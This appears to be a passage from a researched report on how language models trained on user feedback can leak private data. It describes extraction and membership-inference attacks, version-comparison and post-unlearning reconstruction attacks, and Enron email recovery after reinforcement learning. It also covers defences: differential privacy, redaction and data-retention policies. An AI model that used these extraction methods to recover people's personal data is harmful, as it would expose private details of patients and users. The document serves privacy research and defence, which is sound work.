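An investigator could find a message in Iruda's database by searching for it. Nobody can search a model's weights that way, so researchers have to infer what a model has stored from what it writes. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation, which concerns the weights, from extraction, which concerns the outputs, so a model can store text that nobody manages to extract.

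A passage is extractable if some prompt makes the model produce it. Since nobody can try every prompt, researchers usually give the model the beginning of a training example and check whether it writes the rest. A long match is strong evidence of memorisation because the model is very unlikely to produce one by chance. According to Cooper, researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words.

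That minimum suits novels and newspaper articles, but a patient's name and appointment time take up far fewer than 37 words. With short passages, a correct guess can be mistaken for memorisation. Pappu and colleagues give the example of a line of code that breaks off at "range(10". Any competent model will close the bracket, whether or not it was trained on that line.

A model can complete a training example correctly without having memorised it, so researchers compare it with a control model trained without that example. The example is counterfactually memorised if the model that trained on it completes it correctly and the control model does not. For example, if one model trains on a clinic's letter, both models might still finish "If you cannot attend, please call" with "reception". If only the model that trained on the letter can continue "Dear Mrs" with "Adeyemi, your appointment is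 on 3 April", it has memorised the letter.

A strict test would need a new control model for every example, which would be impractical. Pappu and colleagues therefore use one control model that never trained on any of the examples under test. They count a completion as a match if changing about a tenth of its text or less would make it identical to the original. They also exclude targets that are shorter than 10 tokens or closely resemble something in the prompt. These rules prevent false alarms, but they also make the test miss a surname or door code that appears on its own.

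### What each training method stores

Pappu and colleagues used this test to compare the main ways of training on people's judgements. They worked with code completion, where a model fills in a missing piece of a program. To avoid exposing real users, they had a large model write 6,554 short Python programs. Some opened a file, and in about half of those the researchers replaced the file's location with an invented one that looked personal, such as a folder under the name "MeganCollins". They invented 100 such locations, so each appeared in about 15 programs. In the remaining programs, they picked a random line for the model to fill in.

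| How the examples entered training | Programs with a random line missing | Programs with a personal file path missing |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 17.6% memorised | Path reproduced in 50% of completions |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.9% memorised | Path reproduced in 0% of completions |
| IPO, a form of direct preference learning | 18.2% memorised by a 2-billion-weight model, 19.5% by a 7-billion-weight model | 0.6% memorised by either model |

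Direct fine-tuning stores text readily because the text itself is the target, and IPO also trains on the words of the preferred answer.

During reinforcement learning, by contrast, the language model receives only a single score for its own completion and never receives the answer that people preferred. If the score could only be good or bad, identifying one surname among 10,000 would take at least 14 scores, and the model would have to generate the right surname before the reward model could score it as good. In the experiment, the reward model did learn to give high scores to the programs with personal paths, but very little of the private text passes from the reward model into the model that users talk to.

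This argument does not apply to every method that learns from users' reactions. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' self-distillation, the follow-up message produces a separate signal for every token of the old answer. If the receptionist's follow-up contains the right surname, these signals may contain much more information about it than a single score could.

The gap between 17.6% and 0.9% probably exaggerates the advantage of the reward-model route. The directly fine-tuned model went through its data 18 times, in steps more than a thousand times larger than those of the reinforcement learning run. This damaged its coding ability. On a standard test, it filled in 51% of single missing lines correctly, compared with 71% for the control model. Gentler fine-tuning might have stored less. The IPO results come from a different family of models, and the study did not test DPO. IPO stored many ordinary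 lines but few of the personal paths, and the reason is unclear. The path results alone would make direct preference learning look almost as safe as the reward-model route.

A model can also memorise the prompts used in reinforcement learning, which in a deployed assistant are users' requests. Pappu and colleagues gave the trained model the first 50 tokens of a prompt and checked whether it wrote the next 50. After 70 passes through the data, it had memorised fewer than 0.5% of the prompts. The rate stayed below 1% with a larger model and with ordinary language instead of code.

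Developers often run reinforcement learning on a fine-tuned model, so the researchers also tested whether the model would still reproduce data memorised during fine-tuning. They started with a model that reproduced the personal paths in 54.8% of completions, then trained it with reinforcement learning on other programs. The rate stayed at 54.8% when β, the weight of the KL penalty, was 0.5, but fell to 46.8% at β = 0.1 and 12.6% at β = 0.005.

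The penalty preserves memorised data because it preserves all of the starting model's behaviour. The run with the weakest penalty forgot most of the paths, but its score for filling in single lines also fell from 51% to 22%. The model also memorised more of its new prompts when a weaker penalty let it move further from its starting point. Weakening the penalty by lowering β is therefore a poor way to remove private data.

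For the ordinary lines, by contrast, the choice of penalty made little difference. The fine-tuned model had memorised 319 of them, and between 43% and 47% of these remained memorised after reinforcement learning. According to the paper's abstract, most memorised examples persist. That holds for the paths under the two stronger penalties, but by the paper's own test, slightly more than half of the 319 ordinary lines were no longer memorised.

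### Later tests of reinforcement learning and adapters

More recent work supports the view that fine-tuning carries a greater risk of memorisation than reinforcement learning, but gives reasons to doubt that the risk from reinforcement learning is negligible. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) uses membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. This is easier than making the model repeat the record. The experiment mixed 64 known examples into 640 mathematics prompts and kept 64 similar ones out. Fine-tuning left a far stronger trace of the known examples than reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The paper's explanation is that the reward never refers to the target text, so reinforcement learning does not fit that text directly.

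Feedback data can be detectable even when it leaves only a weak trace in a model. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that earlier researchers carried out membership inference on preference data in models trained with DPO and models trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) recovered training examples. Chat models learn to recognise hidden markers that show where a user's message begins. The researchers gave open models only these markers and let them continue the text. Developers introduce the markers late in training, so the models tended to invent user questions and other text resembling training data from that stage.

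One of the models, Open-Reasoner-Zero, was trained on mathematics questions with reinforcement learning, and some of the questions it generated were exact copies of its training questions. Barbero and colleagues compared it with the same model before this training and found that many of the training questions had become more probable. In some cases the probability rose a millionfold, from about one in 100 billion to one in 100,000. An attacker would still need around 100,000 attempts to expect one copy of such a question. The researchers do not know what causes the increase.

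They also argue that comparing texts letter by letter misses at least nine-tenths of what their method recovers. In one example, the model reproduced an arithmetic question and its explanation but changed the incorrect multiple-choice options. A letter-by-letter comparison rated the two texts 70% similar, below the usual 90% threshold. A second model, which compares meanings, scored them 0.99 out of 1.

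The looser measure suits their aim of finding out whether a competitor could copy valuable training data, but it is less suitable for measuring privacy leakage. A letter in the clinic's usual format, with an invented patient and date, might score as a near match without revealing anything about Mrs Adeyemi. The method also requires control over the hidden markers, which users of open models have but users of commercial chat services normally do not.

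Adapters seem to reduce memorisation, at least of the data they are trained on. In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, an old, small language model, on scientific papers published after its release. They then had each model write 1,000 passages and checked these with plagiarism-detection software. When every training passage appeared 20 times and all the weights were trained, the smallest model paraphrased its training data in more than half of its outputs. With a LoRA adapter, the rate stayed near zero however often the passages appeared.

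The adapter may have memorised less partly because it learned less, since full fine-tuning also scored highest on the paper's measure of task performance. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) compared models with similar accuracy on medical questions and still found less memorisation with adapters. It tested federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data.

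Wang and Li's attack was also undirected. They had the model generate text freely from a single marker, without asking about any particular document. Someone who already knows that Mrs Adeyemi attends the clinic can ask about her by name, and may get an answer that would not appear in 1,000 random passages.

### Old data after unrelated training

All of these experiments look for memorised data in a model before it is updated again. But a deployed model goes through further updates, and an update on one subject can expose data from a much earlier stage of training.

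*TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data* (Abascal, Wu and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can query a fine-tuned model and infer whether a record was in its original training data. Most of the tests used image classifiers, but they also included two language models. The attack worked even when the fine-tuning used differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a training run, because the limit did not cover the original training.

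Fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce text from its earlier training. Cooper describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and then extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning commercial models on novels increased their measured recall of other copyrighted books between 2.5 and more than 15 times.

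Cooper accepts that fine-tuning can reveal old training data, but rejects the paper's main measure. That measure counts matches of only five words, and the prompts contain detailed summaries of the passages the model is supposed to remember, so a capable model could rebuild short phrases from the summary. The paper also lacks a test on books published after the models' training, which would show how many matches are false. In one comparison, training GPT-4o on artificial stories tripled the share of *The Handmaid's Tale* it reproduced by this measure, from 6.3% to 19.4%, but its longest exact copy stayed at 18 words. Cooper does accept the paper's long matches, one of about 460 words, as genuine.

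Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, tested for the same effect with personal data and better controls. They used emails from Enron, an American energy company. A US regulator made these emails public during an investigation, and the training data of many language models includes them. They chose 200 people whose addresses did not follow any of six obvious patterns, such as firstname.surname. They also invented 100 people with addresses that appear nowhere in the emails, so any address "recovered" for this group would be a fabrication.

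They then trained three models with reinforcement learning on 1,052 factual questions, such as the birthday of a little-known person. None of the questions or answers contained an email address. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it included the correct fact, 0.1 if it did not, and 0 if it was empty. Before and after training, they asked the models for each person's email address in five wordings and collected ten answers to each. In a separate test, they asked the models to list any Enron email addresses they could.

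| Model | Addresses recovered, out of 200 people | Real addresses listed without a name to go on | Refusals when asked for an address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 before, 10 after | 0 before, 16 after | 86.3% before, 81.2% after |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 10 before, 27 after | 5 before, 65 after | 12.9% before, 7.3% after |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31 before, 74 after | 50 before, 83 after | 8.8% before, 8.8% after |

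The share of addresses recovered from DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, rose from 0.155 to 0.370 after training. The model refused exactly as often as before, so the rise did not come from answering more requests. About 82% of the addresses it listed were real both before and after training, and Qwen3-8B never produced an invented person's address at any point in its training, so more guessing alone does not explain the rise either. Qwen3-8B's scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, showed no lasting decline. Tests of refusals and general ability could therefore miss this leak, just as a knowledge test missed Hillel and colleagues' false feedback.

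Zhang and Mireshghallah suggest that the training made stored information easier to reach. The models practised retrieving obscure facts, and an email address is an obscure fact. This may also explain why Pappu and colleagues found instead that reinforcement learning left memories unchanged or weakened them. Their reward model scored code, not the recall of facts. If so, the effect of a later update depends on what it rewards, and a leak test run before that update does not reliably show what the model will leak afterwards.

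The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The researchers reported the checkpoint with the highest recall for each model, which biases the results upwards. That choice probably doesn't explain the whole increase of 43 people on DeepSeek-V3.1, but the increase on Qwen3-8B was only nine. Refusals on Qwen3.5 fell by almost half, which may explain some of its increase. The MMLU check used just 60 questions, too few to detect a small loss of ability.

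The invented addresses are also an imperfect control. They combine a fragment of a name with a two-digit number, so a model guessing from the company's usual address formats would never produce one. It might still guess a real address whose format is not among the six patterns the researchers excluded. Testing a model that had never seen the Enron emails would show whether the real addresses were memorised or guessed, but the researchers had no such version of these models.

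Zhang and Mireshghallah tested only email addresses from the Enron collection, mostly those of employees of a single American company. These addresses appear in the headers of public messages, often many times, whereas a corrected letter may enter training only once. The researchers trained adapters, which Wang and Li found to protect new data, but old data still leaked. They also used no KL penalty. Pappu and colleagues' results suggest that one would have kept the models closer to their original behaviour, including their tendency to refuse or fail to produce the addresses, but Zhang and Mireshghallah did not test this.

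## What successive versions reveal, and how private training limits it

Pappu and colleagues had to train a control model that had never seen the text in order to tell memorised text from a good guess. When a developer updates a deployed assistant, outsiders get something close to a control model without training one, because the previous version never trained on the new feedback. If the assistant gives "Adeyemi" almost no chance of following "Dear Mrs" on Monday but a noticeable chance on Tuesday, Monday night's training data probably contained the name. Outsiders can't make this comparison if a model is released only once. Daily releases let them make a new comparison every day, and the shorter the interval between versions, the fewer people there are whose feedback could explain the difference.

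### Comparing two versions

A Microsoft team, Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, measured how much such comparisons give away. To compute what they call the differential score of a phrase, they take each token in turn, subtract its probability in the older version from its probability in the newer one, and add up the differences. Suppose the three tokens of a phrase had probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01 before the update, and 0.05, 0.30 and 0.60 after it. Then

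differential score = 0.04 + 0.28 + 0.59 = 0.91.

The highest possible score for three tokens is 3. The relative form divides each difference by the older model's probability, which gives 4 + 14 + 59 = 77. The researchers found this form less sensitive to the random differences between any two training runs. The newer model on its own would write the phrase only about once in 110 attempts (0.05 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.009), and nothing in the output would mark it as private.

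A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ five-word phrases, which is too many to score. The researchers' program therefore builds phrases one word at a time, keeping only the highest-scoring beginnings at each step.

In their best-known example, they trained a model on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments, then retrained it with messages from an online discussion group about the Middle East. When they searched both models starting from the word "Turkey", the second result was "Turkey searched an American plane", a phrase that occurred six times in the messages and never in the Reddit comments. The same search on the newer model alone did not return it in the top 10,000 results. The paper says the phrase made up less than 0.000002% of the training data, which seems to be a slip. Six occurrences of five words make 30 words in 20 million, a fraction of 0.0000015, or 0.00015%, which is still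 very little text.

The search missed the phrase when it didn't have the word "Turkey" to start from. Another sentence, "Israel sealed off the occupied lands", ranked near the top only after the researchers supplied five of its six words. Rare words were much easier to recover than common ones. When planted phrases made up one token in a million, a phrase of rare words scored 2.83 out of 5, and one that mixed rare and common words scored 0.23. Mrs Adeyemi's surname is therefore more exposed than the date of her appointment, although someone who already has the surname can use it as the starting word.

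How much an update reveals also depends on how the developer makes it. Continuing to train the old model on new data left a stronger trace of that data than retraining from scratch. Adding harmless text to the retraining data made almost no difference, even when it doubled the size of the original collection. But when the researchers trained the model on public text after the private data, and compared only the first and last versions, the score of one planted phrase fell from 3.27 to 0.26. A developer can get some of this protection by never releasing the checkpoint that comes straight after training on private data. Cursor can't easily do this because its training method requires it to release every new checkpoint.

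The attacker needs to know how probable each token is after a chosen piece of text, in both versions. Anyone who downloads two versions of an open model can calculate these probabilities, and some programming interfaces report them, but an ordinary chat window shows only the finished text. An attacker could estimate them by asking the same question many times, but a token with a 1% chance turns up about once in 100 answers, and the search needs thousands of such estimates. The attacker must also have queried the older version before it went out of service, unless it is still available, as it is when a company fine-tunes a public model on its own emails.

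### When deletion exposes the deleted text

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues point out that comparing two versions of a model can also reveal data that was removed. If a user asks a developer to delete her data and the developer retrains the model without it, the training sets of the old and new versions differ only by the data she wanted deleted.

The models in that study were small even for 2020. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, tested the idea on two larger ones, Phi-1.5 and Llama2-7B. They fine-tuned each model on a set of documents, then started again from the original model and left out a tenth of the documents. This is exact unlearning, the most thorough kind of deletion, because the second model was never trained on the deleted text.

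Their attack continues a known opening one token at a time. It favours tokens that were more probable before the deletion than after, using

log score = log(after) + w × (log(before) − log(after)),

where w sets how much weight to give the difference. With w = 2, this means squaring the older probability and dividing by the newer one. Suppose a deleted letter said "3 April". After "3", the older model gives "May" a probability of 0.40 and "April" 0.30, while the newer one gives "May" 0.40 and "April" 0.10. The older model on its own would choose "May". The combined scores are 0.40²/0.40 = 0.40 for "May" and 0.30²/0.10 = 0.90 for "April", so the attack picks the right month.

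| Deleted text | Newer version alone | Older version alone | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles, Llama2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Invented patient records | 0% | 14.0% | 21.0% |

The percentages are the share of passages that the attack completed exactly. For the news articles, the attack started with the first half of each passage. Deletion worked against anyone who had only the newer version, but it increased the leak to someone who had also kept the older one. For Llama2-7B, most of that leak existed before the deletion. Comparing the two versions helped most when the older model had memorised the text only moderately well. Wu and colleagues did not test a commercial service or data from users' feedback.

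They also tried two defences. Adding up to ten times as much unrelated text as they had deleted barely reduced the leak. Adding random noise while training the newer model reduced the leak to roughly that of the older version alone, but that much noise left the newer model hardly better than one that had never been fine-tuned. This was a harsh test of noise as a defence, because the older model had trained without any. Nothing done to the newer model could remove what the older one had stored, so noise has to be added from the first release.

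### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from a trained model, whatever attack they use. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that are identical except that one record is missing from one of them. Let M be the training program, which makes some random choices. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of models it might produce,

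Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

If the missing record is the clinic's letter, including or removing it can make any outcome of training at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so someone examining the resulting model can learn almost nothing about whether the letter was in the data. At ε = 8, a common choice in research on language models, the factor is nearly 3,000.

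The allowance δ has to be very small, because a program that published the complete data of one randomly chosen user out of a million would satisfy the definition with δ = 10⁻⁶. Practitioners therefore usually set δ well below one divided by the number of people, according to *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026).

The usual way to meet the definition is DP-SGD, a modified form of ordinary training. At each step, the program picks records at random and for each one calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that determines how that record would change the weights. It then clips the gradients, scaling any that are longer than a limit C down to length C and leaving the rest unchanged. A gradient of length 5C, for example, shrinks to a fifth of its size. Next, the program adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every number in the total,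 with a standard deviation of σ × C, where the developer chooses σ. Finally, it divides the result by the expected number of records picked and uses it to adjust the weights.

Clipping limits how far one record can move the model, and the noise hides movements of that size. With a clipping limit of C = 1 and noise of standard deviation σ = 7, suppose 6,000 corrections show that British clinics put the day first, and each pushes the same weight by 0.05 in the same direction. Together they add up to 300, so the noise hardly matters and the model can learn the convention. The correction containing Mrs Adeyemi's appointment can contribute at most 1, which is too small to distinguish from the noise, so the model can't learn her appointment.

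Large models are harder to train this way because every trained weight gets its own noise, while the limit on each record's total contribution stays the same. The length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights. It is about 11 times as long for a matrix of 16.8 million weights as for a LoRA adapter with 131,000, so researchers often combine private training with adapters.

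### One letter or one receptionist

If each letter counts as a record, the privacy guarantee covers each letter separately and is weaker for the receptionist, who corrects many. For someone with k records, ε becomes kε, and δ also grows. With ε = 1 per letter and 40 corrected letters, her guarantee is ε = 40. The factor e⁴⁰ is more than 10¹⁷, so the guarantee gives her no meaningful protection.

To protect all of a user's data together, the developer can combine everything the user contributed to a training step into one gradient and clip it. Forty letters about dates from the same user can then move the model no further than one letter could. This loses useful information from the most active users, and Zhao and colleagues note that it also changes which training settings work best.

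Even then, the guarantee applies to the account holder, and Mrs Adeyemi never used the assistant. User-level protection covers her as long as only one receptionist writes about her. If three members of staff do, each from their own account, the guarantee for her is three times weaker.

### The budget over a year of updates

Each update that uses a person's data reveals a little more, and an attacker can keep everything the earlier versions revealed. Simply adding up the values of ε gives a valid limit, but a very pessimistic one. A measure called zero-concentrated differential privacy, which Mark Bun and Thomas Steinke proposed in 2016, keeps better accounts. It describes each update by a number ρ, which limits a family of divergences between the outcomes with and without the user. The KL divergence is one of them and can be at most ρ. The values of ρ for successive updates add up, and the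 total converts to ε through

ε = ρ + 2 × √(ρ × ln(1/δ)).

Suppose each nightly update has ρ = 0.01 for any one user. A single noisy step with σ of about 7 gives this value, since ρ = 1/(2σ²) for one clipped contribution. With δ = 10⁻⁶, ln(1/δ) is about 13.8.

| Updates that use this person's data | Total ρ | ε | Most an attacker could be sure, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 68% |
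| 10 | 0.10 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 365 | 3.65 | 17.9 | Practically 100% |

The last column gives an upper limit on how confident an attacker could become that the person's data was in the training set, leaving aside the allowance δ. Real attacks usually do worse. Adding up the values of ε instead would have given about 275 for the year.

The calculation assumes that ρ covers everything the user contributed to an update, that the developer made no other use of her data, and that the attacker may see every version. It still holds when each update starts from the previous model. It also assumes a suitable δ, and 10⁻⁶ is too large for a service with hundreds of millions of users. With δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the three values of ε rise to about 1.0, 3.1 and 22.

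Daily updates can therefore carry a meaningful privacy guarantee only if each person's data enters few of them. With a cap of ten updates a year, the receptionist's corrections could count about once every five weeks. Her privacy loss would still add up from year to year, because later updates can't undo what earlier versions revealed. After ten years under the same cap, her total would be ρ = 1, or ε ≈ 8.4. The developer has to apply this cap, like a cap against false feedback, before unlinking chats from accounts.

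### Keyboards and speech recognition

Google has trained models on this principle for its phone keyboard, Gboard. It uses federated learning, in which the server sends the current model to many phones, each phone trains it on its own data, and only the changes to the weights come back. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) reports that Google has built word-prediction and correction models this way. What people type stays on the phone, but the combined model could still memorise it, so Google clips the changes and adds noise.

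Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe more than twenty such models, with total ρ between 0.2 and 2. Each training round used at least 6,500 phones and noise with σ = 7. A timer on each phone stopped it from taking part again for two to six days, which capped its contributions without the server keeping a record of it. For the models that rank candidate words as someone types, ε was between 5.1 and 9.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. These values come from a slightly tighter conversion than the formula above, which would give 9.9 where Google reports 9.0.

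The loss of quality was small. In American English, users picked the private model's suggestions 0.39% less often than those of the earlier, non-private neural network, though the private model's predictions were 0.11% more accurate. In German, where the private model replaced an older, simpler type of model, users picked its suggestions 8.3% more often. Xu and colleagues announced that all future neural language models in Gboard would need a differential privacy guarantee.

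Gboard had advantages that most assistants lack. Its models were small, with at most 6.4 million weights, Google first trained them on public web pages, and the keyboard has a great many users. The Brazilian Portuguese model drew on about 16.6 million phones, and no phone took part more than three times (ρ = 0.45). The European Portuguese model had only about 830,000 phones available, and each took part up to eight times (ρ = 1.86). A product with 65,000 users would need each user to take part every ten rounds on average, or about 100 times in 1,000 rounds.

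The guarantee also covers only one device, so a person with two phones gets less protection. It does not count the privacy loss from a modest amount of tuning before the main run, and it does not cover a series of models. For example, a Spanish model with ρ = 0.35 replaced an earlier one with ρ = 0.81. If the same phone contributed to both at the maximum rate, its total ρ is 1.16, which by the simple formula raises ε from about 6.0 for the newer model alone to 11.5.

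Most of Gboard's training data is ordinary typing, but *The Gift of Feedback* (Zhou, Prabhavalkar and colleagues, 2023) used federated learning to train Google's speech recognition model on actual user corrections. Each phone kept the audio, the model's transcript and the text the user finally accepted. Training on every edited transcript quickly made the model worse, probably because many people had edited the text to say something different from what they had dictated.

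The researchers then kept only edits that involved one of 241 new or topical words, such as the footballer's name "Mbappe". The error rate on sentences with these words fell from 17.5% to 16.1%. A similar exercise with common first names reduced errors on the names in people's contact lists from 5.7% to 5.4%. The paper gives no differential privacy guarantee. The phones sent only gradients, but a gradient records how a training example would change the model, and the paper describes no limit on how much of that information ends up in the shared model.

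Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that adding a privacy guarantee would do little harm to how well a model learns some words and a lot of harm to how well it learns others. Their model stopped making errors on most of the words that appeared at least 100 times in training, while many rarer words improved only partly. With clipping and noise, a model would still learn a name that thousands of people correct, but not a surname that only one clinic uses. No improvement in the method will change that, because a model that reliably spells the surname after one user's correction has revealed something about that user.

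### Private training of language models

Private training of larger models has improved, but it often still noticeably reduces their quality. In an early attempt, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues trained a model on about 900,000 tokens of text, with no public pre-training. With ε = 5, the share of next words the model predicted correctly fell from about 23% to 12%, and it mostly produced common words. With ε = 111, far too high for a meaningful guarantee, it reached 13%, and the attack still failed. A model with a weak guarantee can therefore be well protected against a particular attack, especially when it has learned little to begin with. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) calls the practical protection for large language models unclear, particularly across different methods of fine-tuning. In *DP-SelFT* (May 2026), Wu judged that the gap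 in quality between private and ordinary fine-tuning "remains substantial", even with adapters.

How much improvement is lost to private training depends on the task. Zhao and colleagues trained a small adapter on a model of 1.5 billion weights, using reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers and a privacy guarantee of ε = 8 for each training problem. The private version kept 85% of the improvement from ordinary training on one mathematics test and 90% on another, but only 45% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. They suggest that noise does the most harm where the model has the most left to learn. The mathematical gains were small, at about three percentage points over a private run with the reward switched off.

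Private supervised fine-tuning did worse on mathematics, where training on full worked solutions produced no measurable improvement over the starting model. The same method matched reinforcement learning on CommonsenseQA, but the target there was only four tokens long. This is discouraging for a developer who wants to train privately on whole corrected letters, though the comparison covers one small model and particular settings.

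Developers can lose less quality to private training by protecting less of the data. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that protects only which of two answers a person preferred. A simple way to do this is to reverse some choices at random, keeping each with a probability of 73% at ε = 1, but this biases the training. Jiang and colleagues instead multiply each pair's contribution by a random factor, chosen so that the average is correct while a single factor reveals little about the choice. This avoids adding noise to every weight, so they could train models of up to 32 billion weights without a notable loss of quality. Repeated passes over the same data still increase the total ε.

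This suits paid annotators who compare answers to public questions, where the choice may reveal their politics but the text is not secret. It does not help the clinic, which needs to keep the letter itself private. Cho and Sun (2026) make this objection in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, using an invented user who asks about changing his medication and mentions that he is a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area with early-onset Parkinson's disease. Protecting only his opinion of the answer would leave these details exposed.

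Cho and Sun therefore protect the whole record: the question, both answers and the choice between them. They add noise only when training the reward model. The original language model then writes several answers, and the private reward model picks the best. This uses no more of the privacy budget, because anything computed from a private result without going back to the data is just as private. In tests with a 2-billion-weight model, their method did better than earlier private methods at every level of ε they tried. The language model's weights never change, so the system can only return answers the model could already write. If a developer then trained the language model with users' real requests as prompts, the guarantee would no longer cover those requests.

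All three methods protect less than a user's full set of contributions. A guarantee for a person who gives feedback every day would require either a cap on her contributions or a calculation like the one for the receptionist's forty letters.

### Redaction and restricted outputs

Redaction, removing or replacing sensitive details before training, has far smaller drawbacks. Software could turn the clinic's letter into "Dear [patient], your appointment is on 03/04", keeping what the letter teaches about dates. If the software catches the name, the name never enters training, so it cannot leak from any version of the model or from a comparison between versions.

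Redaction often misses some personal details. Scatter Lab's automatic process missed first names and places in the messages it published. Even if every name were removed, Cho and Sun's engineer would still be recognisable to his colleagues, since few people share his age, job, region and illness. Redaction also sometimes removes the very information the correction was meant to teach. If the receptionist corrected the spelling of "Adeyemi", removing the name leaves nothing useful to learn.

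A developer can also restrict what the model reveals to users. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues let their attacker see only the few most probable next tokens from the newer version. The fewer tokens the attacker saw, the less the recovered phrases resembled the private messages. Users who only want the top suggestions lose nothing. The restriction is useless once someone has the weights, and it does not stop a model from writing out a memorised letter in an ordinary answer.

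Neither measure comes with a mathematical limit, so the developer has to rely on tests, such as planting invented secrets in the training data and trying to recover them. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) points to two ways such tests can mislead. Tests that use poorly chosen secrets can miss leaks that better ones would reveal, and an average over many records can hide a few that leak badly.

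## Consent, retention and deletion of user data

Redaction and private training protect data that a developer has already decided to use. Most chat services also let users keep their conversations out of training. But even with training turned off in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, the receptionist would still send Mrs Adeyemi's letter to training by pressing thumbs-down on it.

### What users agree to

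Opting out of training at OpenAI applies only to new conversations. If a user rates an answer after opting out, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation, according to its *Data Controls FAQ*. Anthropic has a similar rule, described in *Is my data used for model training?*, and keeps rated conversations for up to five years. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) notes that Anthropic may still process content reported as feedback after a user opts out.

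Google's rule covers more, because feedback can include a whole day of chats. If a user turns off Keep Activity, the setting that saves chats, Google keeps new chats for 72 hours and does not train on them unless the user submits feedback. That feedback can also include uploaded files and material from connected apps. If Google's staff review any of this data, Google keeps that data for up to three years. If the receptionist had written to thirty patients that day, a complaint about one date could send Google all thirty letters.

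Most Meta users could not opt out of AI training, so they had no opt-out for a rating to override. Axios reported in *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) that only people in Brazil and Europe could refuse, although Meta promised not to use deleted content in future training. Meta says it continuously adds people's interactions with its AI to its training data. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) lists feedback among the interactions that Meta collects.

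A business account gives the clinic more protection, but staff can still weaken it by sending feedback. Anthropic does not train on business customers' chats by default, but it may train on a chat if an employee presses the feedback button. In OpenAI's Playground, a page where programmers try out its models, an organisation can switch on a thumbs-down button for its staff. Anyone who presses it can then share the conversation up to that point with OpenAI, including uploaded files.

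King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read 28 privacy policies and related pages from six American companies: these four, Amazon and Microsoft. They concluded that all six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot about using interactions to improve AI models. Four of the six also appeared to train on children's chats. Only Microsoft described removing specific details, such as names and phone numbers, from chats before training, though OpenAI now says it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data. The study is based on the companies' own documents, mostly as of May 2025, and cannot show how they handled the data in practice.

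| Company | Chats on personal accounts | How long the company keeps them | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains unless the user opts out | Some or all indefinitely, according to King and colleagues | No training by default |
| Anthropic | Trains unless the user turns the setting off | Up to 5 years if training is on; deleted chats otherwise go within 30 days | No training by default, except on feedback |
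| Google | Trains while Keep Activity is on | 18 months by default; up to 3 years for chats that staff have reviewed | Separate terms may apply to work and school accounts |
| Meta | Trains, with an opt-out only in some places | No fixed limit, according to King and colleagues | May use customers' chats with a business's AI agent |

King and colleagues object that consumers have to look for the level of privacy that paying organisations get by default. They recommend that developers train on chats only if users opt in, and filter out personal details either way. An opt-in would still record the receptionist's choice but not that of Mrs Adeyemi, who has no account and has not agreed to anything.

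### Deleting data from a trained model

Deleting a chat does not remove its effect on a model. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* explains that if a user turns training off, the company excludes old and new chats from future training, but the data stays in models already trained and in training runs already in progress.

The easiest response to a deletion request is therefore to remove the letter from the dataset before the next training run. This works if the next model starts from a checkpoint that was never trained on the letter. Until the developer releases that model, the old one stays in use.

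Full retraining, the exact unlearning that Wu and colleagues used, removes the letter from the current model as well. The developer goes back to the last checkpoint from before the letter and trains again on everything else. The developer doesn't have to test whether the letter is gone, although someone who kept the older model can still compare the two to look for what was removed. Full retraining also takes a lot of computation, because if the letter was one of a million corrections, the developer has to train on the other 999,999 again.

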